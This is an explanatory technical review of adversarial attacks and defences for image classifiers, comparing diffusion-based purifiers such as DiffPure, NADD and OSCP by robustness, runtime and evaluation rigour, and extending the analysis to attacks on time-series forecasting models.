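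Randomness also makes DiffPure harder to attack. DiffPure adds new noise on every run, so the gradient from a single run is partly random. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradients from several runs at each attack step. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 69.0% robust accuracy for DiffPure when the attack used one run per step and 56.0% when it averaged ten, which needs ten times as much computation.

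### Retests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%. Several groups have since tested it with the same budget, including Lee and Kim (2023) in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

| Test | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure paper, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with averaging, surrogate purifier | 46.84% |
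| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Checkpointed gradients and an extra loss | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 20 steps, averaging 10 runs | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 200 steps, averaging 20 runs | 48.93% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD with adaptive step size, exact gradients, 100 steps, averaging 20 runs | 45.69% |

The 55.96% figure is newer than the 46.88% figure but higher, because it comes from a short attack that needs little compute. The same researchers got 48.93% from a longer attack. The figures therefore don't show DiffPure growing weaker each year. Besides trying to fool the classifier, the attack by Kang and colleagues pushes the partly denoised images away from the noised images at the same steps, which provides a usable gradient in the middle of the long calculation.

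Lee and Kim's results help explain DiffPure's original robust accuracy of 70.64%. Using PGD, they measured 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate purifier's gradients. AutoAttack, the standard choice for adversarially trained classifiers, gave 63.60% with the surrogate's gradients. DiffPure's first evaluation therefore combined poor gradients with an attack that works less well on randomised defences.

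The test sets are small because the attacks are slow. With about 500 images, the 95% margin of error is roughly four percentage points. Every result that Kang and colleagues report for their attack is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that they tested 128 images and had a margin of nearly nine points. The differences between 45.69%, 46.84%, 46.88% and 48.93% therefore mean little, and a figure in the mid-forties is a fair summary. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, they got 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

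Measured robustness also depends on how evaluators count a successful attack. Du and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful the first time a random run gives the wrong label will include some lucky runs. When they reran the attack from *DiffAttack*, saved the perturbed images and purified them afresh, accuracy was 55.5%, or 61.6% with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 purified copies. The published accuracy of 46.88% may therefore have overstated that attack's strength, although Du and colleagues' own attack reduced accuracy to the same level under the stricter count.

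DiffPure is now well behind the best adversarially trained classifiers, which reach 72.0% on CIFAR-10 at this budget. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 24% and 33% for two purified classifiers on 100 images, compared with 56.4% for the best adversarially trained model. Purification compares better against perturbations the trained classifier never encountered. Under an ℓ2 attack at a budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy, or 77.7% with 50 averaged copies, while the best model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations kept 73.7%. The classifiers and test sets differ, so these results show only that the two defences are close under that attack.

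### Low-frequency perturbations and TARO

All these tests limit how much the attacker may change the pixel values. DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, instead uses a measure of how similar two images look to a person. It also keeps its changes at low spatial frequencies, so they vary gradually across the image, like soft shading. A denoiser leaves such changes in place because soft shading is normal in photographs.

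Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, tested this attack on two standard purifiers: a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, and a purifier that denoises in one step. Both scored 0.0%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones in the mid-forties, because the attacker had a different kind of budget. The test did not include an adversarially trained classifier, so it does not show whether purification or adversarial training copes better with such perturbations.

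Their own purifier, TARO, does not follow a fixed path from noise back to an image. It adjusts the input over many rounds. In each round, the program adds a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another, then denoises each in a single step. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps detail but may also keep some of the perturbation. The other gives a coarse estimate u_c, which loses both. The program then moves the image towards

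u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c).

Setting γ to 1 would select the fine estimate. The best ℓ∞ results came with γ = 1.5, which puts the target beyond the fine estimate. If a colour value is 0.40 in the coarse estimate and 0.50 in the fine one, the target is 0.55.

A variant, TARO-2-AA, adds a second model that has learned from generated attacks what perturbations look like. AAOpt, an earlier method by the same researchers, uses such a model with a single noise level. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

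| Purifier | PGD, approximate gradients | AutoAttack, gradients through the whole purifier | DiffBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARO-2 | 88.3% | 71.1% | not reported |
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% |

Giving the attacker complete gradients lowers plain TARO-2's accuracy by 17 points, and DiffPure's accuracy also fell in this setting. Plain TARO-2 is also weak against ℓ2 perturbations, with 69.2% accuracy, unless the developer adds a term that penalises disagreement between the estimates. Complete gradients do not lower TARO-2-AA's accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is only a few points below its clean accuracy of about 92%.

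Such a small loss could mean that the defence is very good or that the attack failed to find the damaging direction. Wesego and Rooshenas give an example of such a failed attack. The two versions of CLIPure, another purifier that works by optimisation, were reported to have robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. The test software had treated part of the purifier's calculation as constant, so the attack's gradients ignored how that part changes with the input. With the gradients corrected, both versions had a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

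The developers made the corresponding check on TARO-2-AA, which counts in its favour. But they ran all these tests themselves, on 128 images for AutoAttack and 64 for DiffBreak. Their complete-gradient test also used AutoAttack, which was much less effective than PGD against DiffPure in Lee and Kim's tests. The 90.1% result is promising, but researchers who are trying to break the defence still need to confirm it. Like ADBM, TARO-2-AA depends on training with generated attacks.

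### The price of an attack

*Keep It Real* makes the strongest case that diffusion purifiers are hard to attack in practice. The attacks needed so much computation that the paper left diffusion models out of its main experiments. In a small separate test on Lee and Kim's improved purifier, about 72% of attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 succeeded, leaving roughly 20% accuracy. The paper concludes that attacks are possible despite the computation they require, and that a purifier is not necessarily robust just because its gradient is hard to compute.

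Liu and colleagues' longer attack on 1,024 ImageNet pictures took about seven days on eight consumer graphics processors, or 1.3 processor-hours per picture. That is practical for someone who wants to get one valuable image past a filter, but probably not for someone who wants to do it with a million images.

Slow purifiers also take evaluators a long time to attack, so evaluators use fewer attack steps. For one compressor in *Keep It Real*, accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1% after ten steps and 19.2% after 400. A slow purifier's robustness figure is therefore likely to be too high if it comes from ten or twenty steps.

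Attackers who cannot compute gradients do much worse. Kang and colleagues tried two attacks that only send inputs and observe outputs, and these lowered DiffPure's accuracy only from 89.0% on clean inputs to 83.4% and 82.8%. But the diffusion model that a purifier uses is often publicly available, so an attacker may be able to copy the purifier and compute gradients with a substitute classifier behind it.

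### Three explanations of why purification works

DiffPure's developers explained their results by saying that added noise masks the perturbation and denoising then recovers the original picture. Liu and Wei found that purification usually moves the attacked image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change in any single value rose from 0.03 to 0.32. Structural similarity, a standard score for how alike two images look, fell from 0.97 to 0.80.

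Liu and Wei found that FID, which compares groups of images, improved after purification. This fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which purified images resemble clean images as a group even if each one has moved away from its own original. A return to the general distribution of photographs may be part of what happens, but across different purifiers and depths, a better FID did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

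Liu and colleagues argue that randomness provides most of the protection. They compared a version of DiffPure that adds noise only at the start with one that also adds fresh noise at each denoising step. When the attacker knew the starting noise in advance, the first version lost almost all its robustness, but the second kept much of it. The second lost most of its robustness only when the attacker also knew the later noise. On this account, the purifier works mainly by preventing the attacker from knowing which perturbation to use, rather than by removing the perturbation.

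Liu and Wei independently reached a similar result. With a purifier of the second type, robust accuracy was 71.9% under an ordinary attack and 23.7% when the attacker knew all the noise. They also found that perturbations optimised for different draws of noise had an average correlation of only 0.08, so a perturbation that works well for one draw is nearly useless for another. Averaging over runs raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given draw to only 0.17.

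Liu and Wei propose that compression explains the remaining 23.7%. When they fixed the noise and purified many slightly different versions of one picture, the versions' distance from their average fell from about 1.00 to about 0.24. It grew to 3.28 when the noise was allowed to vary. The denoising steps pull nearby images towards a common point, which changes with each draw of the noise.

For a purifier f with fixed noise, a clean image x and a small random change η, the compression rate is

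‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

At DiffPure's usual depth, the compression rate was 0.231, so a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier at about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the undefended classifier can withstand on each purified image, and from this they predicted a robust accuracy of 26.0%. They measured 23.7%. For two other ways of running the denoising steps, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9% for one, and predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9% for the other. Compression also accounts for the effect of depth. After ten steps of noise, the rate was 0.552 and robust accuracy was 0.1%, while after 150 steps the rate was 0.201 and robust accuracy was 35.3%.

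The compression rate describes random changes, but an attacker can choose the changes that the purifier compresses least. Liu and Wei's analysis implies that these are changes that turn one natural-looking picture into another, which the denoiser has learned to preserve. That would explain why low-frequency perturbations defeat standard purifiers, although Liu and Wei did not test DiffBreak.

Randomness and compression can both help explain purification's robustness, and the evidence for each is better than the evidence that purification restores the original picture. Randomness provides a smaller share of the protection as attacks improve, while compression protects even against an attacker who knows the noise. Against Liu and Wei's ordinary attack, randomness added 48 points to the 23.7% accuracy. An attack that averaged over runs reduced accuracy to 59.3%, and Du and colleagues' exact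 gradients reduced a similar purifier's accuracy to 40.2%.

Liu and colleagues tried to strengthen the part of the defence that does not depend on randomness. They trained the diffusion model further on classifier-fooling perturbations that they had reshaped to resemble ordinary noise. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.9% to 55.8% under their longer attack, and accuracy also improved when the attacker knew the noise. Purifiers trained with one classifier also helped protect other classifiers. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%.

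### Repeated tries and averaged copies

An attacker facing a live service does not normally know the noise in advance, so randomness does lower the chance that any one request succeeds. But the attacker may be able to send the same image again. If each try succeeds with probability 0.1, and the service draws new noise each time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

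If an attack has an independent one-in-ten chance of surviving purification on each try, the chance of at least one success passes 0.9 after 22 tries. The attacker needs no further optimisation, only the ability to keep submitting. For a system that checks identities or filters forbidden images, one success may be enough. In a web shop, the attacker need not resubmit, because if the shopping agent purifies a seller's altered photograph afresh on each visit, the attack succeeds on about one visit in ten.

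Two purifiers with the same robust accuracy can differ in how well they withstand repeated tries with the same image. Suppose both score 90%. The first always lets through the same tenth of the perturbed images and always stops the rest, while the second lets every perturbed image through a tenth of the time. After ten tries per image, the first still stops 90% of the images, but the second stops only about 35%. An evaluator can tell the two apart only by purifying each perturbed image many times.

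The service can make an attack less likely to succeed by chance if it purifies several copies of each input and takes a majority vote. If each copy goes wrong with probability 0.1, a majority of nine copies goes wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and an attacker who tries ten times succeeds less than 1% of the time. This requires purifying nine images for each request. Voting helps the attacker, however, if the perturbation fools the classifier on more than half of single copies. At 60%, it fools a majority of nine up to 73% of the time.

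In Du and colleagues' tests, averaging over 50 copies raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% and its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 70.0% to 77.7%, but lowered its accuracy under the stronger ℓ∞ attack from 45.7% to 42.8%. Averaging also removes some of the protection that randomness provides, because an attacker who averages gradients over many runs optimises against the purifier's typical behaviour, and a service that averages many copies behaves that way nearly every time.

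A service could instead use the same noise for every request, so that resubmitting an image always gives the same answer. It would then have to keep that noise secret, since accuracy in Liu and Wei's results is 23.7% when the attacker knows it. Deriving the noise from a secret key and the image avoids using one secret pattern for every request, but an attacker can get new noise by changing one pixel. The service would therefore have to recognise near-identical images and limit how often anyone can submit them.

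## How long purification takes and how far it can be shortened

The original DiffPure took several seconds to purify one picture, even on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor from 2017. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports that classifying a single ImageNet picture took 0.062 seconds without purification. With purification, it took 5.58 seconds at a depth of 0.05, 11.13 at 0.1 and 17.14 at 0.15. Because of these times, DiffPure's developers ruled out real-time use, but they suggested trying faster samplers, and several groups have since shortened the process.

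### Time per network evaluation

At a depth of 0.1, DiffPure runs its network 100 times in sequence, so each network evaluation took about

(11.13 − 0.062) / 100 ≈ 0.11 seconds.

The other two depths give almost the same time per evaluation, so the total time for N evaluations was roughly 0.062 + 0.11 × N seconds. Even a single evaluation would bring the total to 0.17 seconds, nearly three times as long as classifying the picture without purification. With this network and processor, taking fewer steps could not by itself make the added time small, so each evaluation would also have to become faster.

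A newer processor shortens purification without changing the purifier or reducing robustness. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, timed DiffPure at 4.13 seconds on an H100, 2.7 times as fast as on the V100. Purification is still slow because DiffPure runs 100 evaluations in sequence, at 0.041 seconds each.

The CIFAR-10 timings suggest that purification could be shortened further. A CIFAR-10 photograph has one sixty-fourth as many pixels as a 256-by-256 ImageNet picture, yet purifying and classifying it at a depth of 0.1 took 10.56 seconds on the V100, nearly as long as for the ImageNet picture. The two purifiers use different networks, but the processor probably spent much of its time starting small operations rather than calculating. Better software could reduce that overhead. A service could also purify several pictures together in little more time than one takes, so it would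 handle more pictures per second, though each would still go through the whole sequence.

### Fewer steps

A diffusion model can use a simple rule to remove a little noise, because only a narrow range of slightly cleaner pictures fits any noisy one. Over a large step, quite different pictures may fit, and a network that predicts their average produces a blur. Fewer network evaluations mean larger steps, and Wang and colleagues' diffusion models made far worse images with five evaluations than with 50. Large steps should harm purification less than generation, because the picture is still mostly visible at the noise level DiffPure usually uses.

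Fast samplers can also weaken the defence by removing randomness. Many of them add no fresh noise as they turn the noisy image back into a clean one. When DiffPure's developers tried such a sampler on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Later attacks reduced the 70.6% to the mid-forties, so some of that gap arose because the 2022 attack was weak against randomized defences. A developer who changes the sampler still has to retest robustness.

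NADD, the purifier that Nguyen and colleagues built, needs 29 steps on ImageNet and uses far more noise than DiffPure. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments the noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with about 0.33 for DiffPure in the same units. A denoiser could not recover the original picture from so much noise, so NADD mixes the input back in during the early denoising steps. Its update amounts to

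x_next = (1 − w) · x_denoised + w · (x_in + u),

where x_denoised is the result of an ordinary denoising step, x_in is the input, u is a random shift whose length stays between two limits, and the weight w shrinks as the noise falls.

If the input contains a perturbation, this mixing restores it along with the picture. NADD limits this in two ways: the random shift keeps the target at least a minimum distance from the input, and the program sets w to zero once the noise falls below a threshold, so the last steps run without any pull towards the input. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the threshold, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. The guided purifier, which pulls the image towards the input throughout, failed similarly in Sun and colleagues' tests.

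Stopping the pull earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, because the denoiser could then change the picture more. Adding fresh noise during denoising also improved robustness against ℓ∞ attacks but lowered clean accuracy. The best settings differed between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so developers have to tune NADD for a particular type of attack.

NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure on the same processor. Each NADD step takes about 0.037 seconds, close to DiffPure's 0.041, so nearly all of the saving comes from taking fewer steps. Nguyen and colleagues report a 47-fold speedup over Lee and Kim's purifier, which repeats the process eight times and took 46.98 seconds, but their timings give a ratio of 43.5.

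### Distillation into one step

A consistency model can cross the whole distance in one step. Developers make one by distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce the result of an existing model's many steps. The new network f has to satisfy

f(z_t, t) = f(z_s, s)

for any two points z_t and z_s on the same path from noise to picture. Since every point on the path gives the same answer, the program can jump from any noise level straight to the clean end.

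Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, used this idea to build OSCP, a purifier based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It works on Stable Diffusion's compressed representation of a picture, which is much smaller than the picture itself. During training, the program finds a perturbation δ of the representation z that fools a classifier, then mixes it in with the noise n:

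z*_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · (n + δ).

The network learns to recover z, so it learns to treat the perturbation as part of the noise. Adversarial training of diffusion models has the same aim.

To purify a picture, OSCP does the following:

1. Encode the picture and add random noise to the result.
2. Extract the outlines in the picture with a standard edge detector, which has no trainable parameters.
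3. Run the denoising network once, with a second network (ControlNet) steering it to keep the outlines.
4. Decode the result into a picture.

The count of one network evaluation covers only the denoising network, but the encoder, the decoder and ControlNet also have to run. On a processor that Lei and colleagues call an F40, the whole purification takes about 0.05 seconds for a 256 by 256 pixel image, 0.1 seconds at 512 by 512 and 0.5 seconds at 1,024 by 1,024. In the same tests, DiffPure took about 10 seconds for the smallest size with 100 steps, and 145 seconds for the largest.

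OSCP takes the same time at any depth, so the developer can choose the depth based on accuracy alone. Raising the depth from 20 to 250 noise steps increased accuracy on pictures attacked with a budget of 8/255 from 43.4% to 68.4%, but reduced clean accuracy from 81.2% to 76.6%. At the usual depth of 200, clean accuracy on 10,000 pictures was 77.6%, compared with 80.6% without purification.

Distillation makes purification less independent, because training OSCP takes 20,000 updates and requires attacks on a particular classifier, a ResNet-50. The trained purifier still works with other classifiers and other pictures. With the same weights, it also protected three face-recognition models, although it was trained only on ImageNet pictures.

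### A bridge from attacked to clean images

DBLP, a purifier that Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, distilled from the same version of Stable Diffusion, takes about 0.2 seconds. Its training aims to connect attacked pictures at the noisy end of the path to clean pictures at the other. The program constructs its training inputs as

z̃_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · n + b_t · δ, with b_t = α_T (1 − α_t) / [ √α_t (1 − α_T) ],

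where T is the last noising step. Huang and colleagues derive b_t so that the purifier does not need to know δ when it runs.

The formula leaves very little of the perturbation in the training data. The weight b_t is zero for a picture without noise and grows only to √α_T, the weight of the original picture at the last noising step, which is close to zero by design. When a purifier adds noise to a real attacked picture, the perturbation has a weight of √α_t, which is far larger at the depths purifiers use. The bridge may therefore have less effect than its name suggests.

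In the experiments, the bridge raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures to 75.6%, from 73.5% with ordinary consistency distillation. Accuracy was 65.1% without any distillation, so most of the improvement came from distillation itself. DBLP also replaces OSCP's single edge map with a combination of maps taken from copies of the picture blurred to different degrees, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points and preserved more detail. The purified pictures had a structural similarity of 0.77 to the clean originals, compared with 0.73 for OSCP and 0.72 for DiffPure. This similarity matters when the protected model edits or describes the picture.

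### Smaller purifiers

One denoising step with a large network may still be too slow for a drone or a robot. Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) designed LightPure, a purifier for such machines, and ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer from Nvidia. LightPure adds noise in two large steps, then removes it in one pass through a GAN's generator.

The GAN addresses the blurring that large denoising steps cause. The discriminator can distinguish a blurred average from a real picture, so the generator must produce one sharp picture. The loss also rewards structural similarity to the original, because a sharp picture of the wrong thing would not help the classifier.

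Khalili and colleagues report that LightPure is up to ten times as fast as diffusion purifiers and twice as fast as earlier GAN purifiers. They say diffusion purification takes hundreds of milliseconds per image on a mobile device, so a tenfold speedup would reduce that to tens of milliseconds. The diffusion purifiers in that comparison must already have been much lighter than the original DiffPure, which took over ten seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a data-centre processor.

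LightPure was tested on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Its small generator can restore small pictures of a few kinds of object, but it may not handle the variety in ImageNet. This limitation matters less for a machine that only has to recognise road signs.

### A defence without diffusion

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) replaces the generative model with four tiny filters, which it applies at random in front of an unchanged classifier. Each filter has two layers and adds a small correction to the picture. Counted from the published design, each has fewer than 1,000 parameters. The filters add 0.4 milliseconds to the time it takes to classify an ImageNet picture.

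So small a filter cannot restore a picture, and DRIFT works differently from purification. It tries to make the attacker's gradients contradict one another. If g_i and g_j are the gradients that an attacker computes through filters i and j, Guesmi and Shafique define their consensus as

Γ = [ (g_i · g_j) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_j‖) ]²,

which is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Training keeps the classifier's answers right on clean and attacked pictures while pushing a closely related measure of consensus down. A perturbation that works through one filter should then do little through the others, and an attacker who averages the gradients should learn little.

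When the attacker averaged gradients over the filters, a ResNet-v2 classifier kept 53.8% robust accuracy with the training terms that separate the gradients and 3.7% without them. Guesmi and Shafique checked the gradients against direct measurements of how the loss changes and found the gradients accurate.

An attack can still be poorly directed even when its gradients are accurate. The supporting theorem concerns a perturbation crafted through one filter and then tried on the others. An attacker who knows all four filters can look for a perturbation that defeats them all, and can compute the average over the four exactly instead of estimating it from random runs. The published attacks ran for 40 steps, so a longer attack on all four filters jointly would be a natural next test. Many of the paper's ImageNet figures are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images and a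 margin of error of about seven points.

### Times and accuracies side by side

The table lists ImageNet results for a perturbation budget of 4/255. It omits LightPure because that method was tested on other images. A dash means that a detail is missing or that a figure was left out because it does not belong with the rest of the row.

| Defence | Processor | Image size | Steps or network evaluations | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
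|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, original tests | V100 | 256 × 256 | 150 | 17.14 s | 67.8% | 40.9% | AutoAttack through the purifier |
| DiffPure, NADD tests | H100 | 256 × 256 | 100 | 4.13 s | – | – | – |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | H100 | 256 × 256 | 620 | 46.98 s | 70.7% | 42.2% | Sources disagree |
| NADD | H100 | 256 × 256 | 29 | 1.08 s | 76.2% | 44.2% | AutoAttack through the purifier |
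| DiffPure, OSCP tests | F40 | – | 150 | 11 s | 75.8% | 73.0% | AutoAttack, apparently on the classifier alone |
| OSCP | F40 | 512 × 512 | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.6% | 74.2% | AutoAttack, apparently on the classifier alone |
| DBLP | – | – | – | 0.2 s | 78.0% | 74.8% | AutoAttack, apparently on the classifier alone |
| DRIFT | – | – | None | 0.0004 s (added) | 84.7% | 50.1% | AutoAttack with averaged gradients |

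Times can be compared only within the same set of tests, so the three H100 rows can be compared with each other, as can the two F40 rows. Huang and colleagues timed three methods on equipment they do not name. DBLP took 0.2 seconds, OSCP 0.8 and DiffPure 53, which makes DBLP four times as fast as OSCP. The 0.1 seconds listed for OSCP comes from a different set of tests. DBLP's new sampler explains little of its lead over OSCP, since it cut the time only from 0.27 to 0.23 seconds.

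Guesmi and Shafique claim that DRIFT is 28,000 times as fast as DiffPure at a depth of 0.1. Their DiffPure times equal the 2022 V100 times minus the classification time, so they apparently copied the old figures instead of measuring again. Running DiffPure on a newer processor would shrink the ratio, but DRIFT would still be thousands of times as fast.

Step counts are only a rough guide to running time, even on the same processor. A single run of Lee and Kim's purifier took 15.88 seconds for 200 steps on the H100, or 0.079 seconds per step, nearly twice as long as a DiffPure step.

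The robust accuracies fall into two groups that should not be compared with each other. In the rows with figures above 70%, the attacker probably computed the perturbation on the classifier alone. In its original tests, DiffPure kept 67.0% accuracy under that kind of attack and 40.9% when the perturbation was computed through the purifier as well. DBLP's main ImageNet comparison lists 74.8% for DBLP and 43% to 44% for DiffPure, so most of the apparent lead comes from the choice of attack.

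### Memory and energy

Guesmi and Shafique report that DiffPure uses about 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.03 gigabytes for their filters. Taking fewer steps does not reduce the memory a purifier needs, because the whole network has to stay loaded whether it runs once or 100 times. OSCP and DBLP still need a complete copy of Stable Diffusion's denoising network, which could be too large for a small device even if the delay were acceptable.

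Running time gives a rough upper limit on energy use. A V100 draws at most about 300 watts, so purifying one ImageNet picture with 100 steps uses up to 3,300 joules, or 0.9 watt-hours. Classifying the picture uses up to 19 joules. The real figures are probably lower because the processor does not seem to have been fully busy. Purifying pictures in batches would further reduce the energy per picture. A faster purifier that needs fewer evaluations saves energy in about the same proportion as time.

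### Whether the fast purifiers met strong attacks

OSCP and DBLP were also tested against Diff-PGD, which Lei and colleagues describe as the strongest attack against diffusion purifiers. The attack ran for ten steps with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the robust accuracy of several ImageNet classifiers when each purifier processes their input images.

| Classifier | DiffPure | OSCP | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
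| ResNet-50 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 49.4% | 56.5% | 59.4% |
| Swin-B | 45.1% | 53.9% | 58.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.6% | 34.1% | 38.2% |

Both one-step purifiers beat DiffPure in every row, so distillation does not seem to have reduced robustness relative to DiffPure. The absolute figures are less reassuring, because DiffPure kept 53.8% accuracy here but only 40.9% in its original tests, even though those tests used the same type of classifier and half the budget. A ten-step Diff-PGD attack is therefore weaker than the 2022 attack, which later work showed was also too weak.

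Lei and colleagues did not average the attack's gradients over several runs, arguing that their one-step model is deterministic. But their method, OSCP, adds random noise to the encoded picture before that step, and they fixed the random seed in all their experiments. A live service that draws new noise for each request would have a random purifier, and averaging gradients usually makes an attack on a random purifier stronger.

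A thorough test of a fast purifier would not take long. An attack with 200 steps that averages 20 runs at each step needs 4,000 forward and backward passes through the purifier. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the attack takes about ten minutes per picture for OSCP, at 0.05 seconds per purification, and 33 hours for DiffPure, at 10 seconds. The speed also helps real attackers, so a fast purifier loses the protection that DiffPure gets from being slow to attack.

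Of the fast diffusion purifiers, NADD was tested against the strongest attack. Its denoising process is short enough that Nguyen and colleagues could compute gradients through all the steps, and they averaged these over 20 runs. NADD's 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet is still probably too high, because it was measured with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 59.5% under a 200-step PGD attack that also averaged its gradients. DiffPure scored 46.8% in the same PGD comparison, so NADD was more robust than DiffPure as well as faster.

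Nguyen and colleagues call 44.2% a record for both adversarial training and purification, but the adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison reached at most 39.1%. Lei and colleagues list two adversarially trained classifiers that kept 57.7% and 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same budget. Those two use a larger network than the ResNet-50 behind NADD, which accounts for part of the difference. They also avoid the extra second that purification adds.

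### Spending more time to gain robustness

The evidence that slower purifiers are more robust is weak. Lee and Kim's eight-run purifier takes 11 times as long as DiffPure on the H100 and scores 9 points higher on CIFAR-10 under PGD, at 55.8%, but NADD scores higher still in about a fortieth of the time. Extra denoising steps made DBLP much slower but improved its robust accuracy only slightly. The energy-based purifier that Du and colleagues attacked takes many more steps than DiffPure but was far less robust.

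Wesego and Rooshenas's TARO purifies a picture in repeated rounds, each of which denoises two copies of it, so R rounds take 2R network evaluations. The program can denoise both copies at once, but it must finish each round before starting the next. At 0.041 seconds per evaluation, 100 rounds on an ImageNet-sized picture would take about eight seconds, or roughly four if running the copies together halves the time. Even with one-step denoising, TARO is therefore fast only if very few rounds are enough.

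The extra rounds do not clearly make TARO-2 more robust, either. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, plain TARO-2 scored the same as NADD, which uses a single short run. TARO-2-AA scored higher, but it used a model trained on generated attacks. OSCP and DBLP also learn from generated attacks, but they do so before deployment, so users do not wait for it.

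## Both defences applied to forecasting models

A forecasting model cannot ignore small changes to its input as freely as an image classifier can, because a slight rise in the latest readings may be the start of a real increase. Those readings are also the best place to tamper, because they are the best evidence about the next hour. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each past reading affected a forecast and found that the most influential readings clustered at the end of the input window.

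If a forecasting model outputs a probability distribution, an attacker can also change its spread without moving its centre. Suppose a grid operator keeps enough generating capacity ready to cover demand 99% of the time. If the forecast is a normal distribution centred on 100 megawatts with a standard deviation of 5, the operator prepares for about 112 megawatts. An attack that cuts the standard deviation to 2 lowers that figure to about 105, and an evaluator who checks only the central forecast will miss the change.

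### A linear forecaster under attack

The simplest kind of forecaster multiplies each of the last few readings by a weight and adds up the results. With three readings, the forecast is

ŷ = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2 + w_3 · x_3,

where x_1 is the latest reading. Suppose an attacker can move each reading by up to ε = 2. As with the toy cat classifier, the attacker does most damage by raising readings with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones, or the reverse, which shifts the forecast by ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + |w_3|). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast moves by at most 2 × 1.0 = 2.0. With weights of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3, it can move by 2 × 2.6 = 5.2. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so both forecasters get a constant series exactly right, and a test on quiet data would not show the difference.

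Adversarial training normally needs PGD to solve the inner half of its min-max objective, but here a formula does it. If the error on unaltered readings is e, the attacker can always push the forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The worst error is therefore |e| plus the shift above, and the developer minimises

average of |e| + ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + |w_3|).

Training takes no longer than usual, because no attack has to run. The second term is the lasso penalty, which statisticians use to keep models simple. With squared errors, the formula is more complicated but still penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

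The penalty makes a forecaster slower to follow a trend. Suppose demand has gone from 100 to 110 to 120 and will reach 130 next. The first set of weights gives a forecast of 113, and the second gives 122. If the weights add up to 1, the sum of their absolute values is smallest when none is negative. The forecast is then a weighted average of past readings and cannot exceed the highest one. To predict a higher value, the forecaster needs at least one negative weight, which lets an attacker shift the forecast further.

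Even under attack, the cautious forecaster can have a larger worst error than the responsive one. On the rising series, its worst error is 17 + 2 = 19, compared with 8 + 5.2 = 13.2 for the responsive forecaster. When demand is flat, the worst errors are 2 for the cautious forecaster and 5.2 for the responsive one. They are equal when demand rises by about 3.6 an hour. Adversarial training on mostly quiet data will therefore favour the cautious weights, although operators often depend on forecasts most when demand is changing quickly.

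### Attacks on time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from data in many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six such models on eight datasets, giving each model 128 past readings. The attacker could alter between a quarter of the readings and all of them, starting with the latest. Each reading could move by at most ε · var(x), where var(x) is the variance of the readings and ε ranges from 0.25 to 1.

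Setting the attack budget as a multiple of the variance is awkward because the size of the allowed change then depends on the unit. If a factory's consumption has a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts, ε = 0.5 allows changes of 50 kilowatts. If the same data were in megawatts, it would allow changes of only 0.05 kilowatts. The rule makes sense if the series is first standardised to have a variance of 1. Even then, the largest budget allows changes of a whole standard deviation, which are not subtle.

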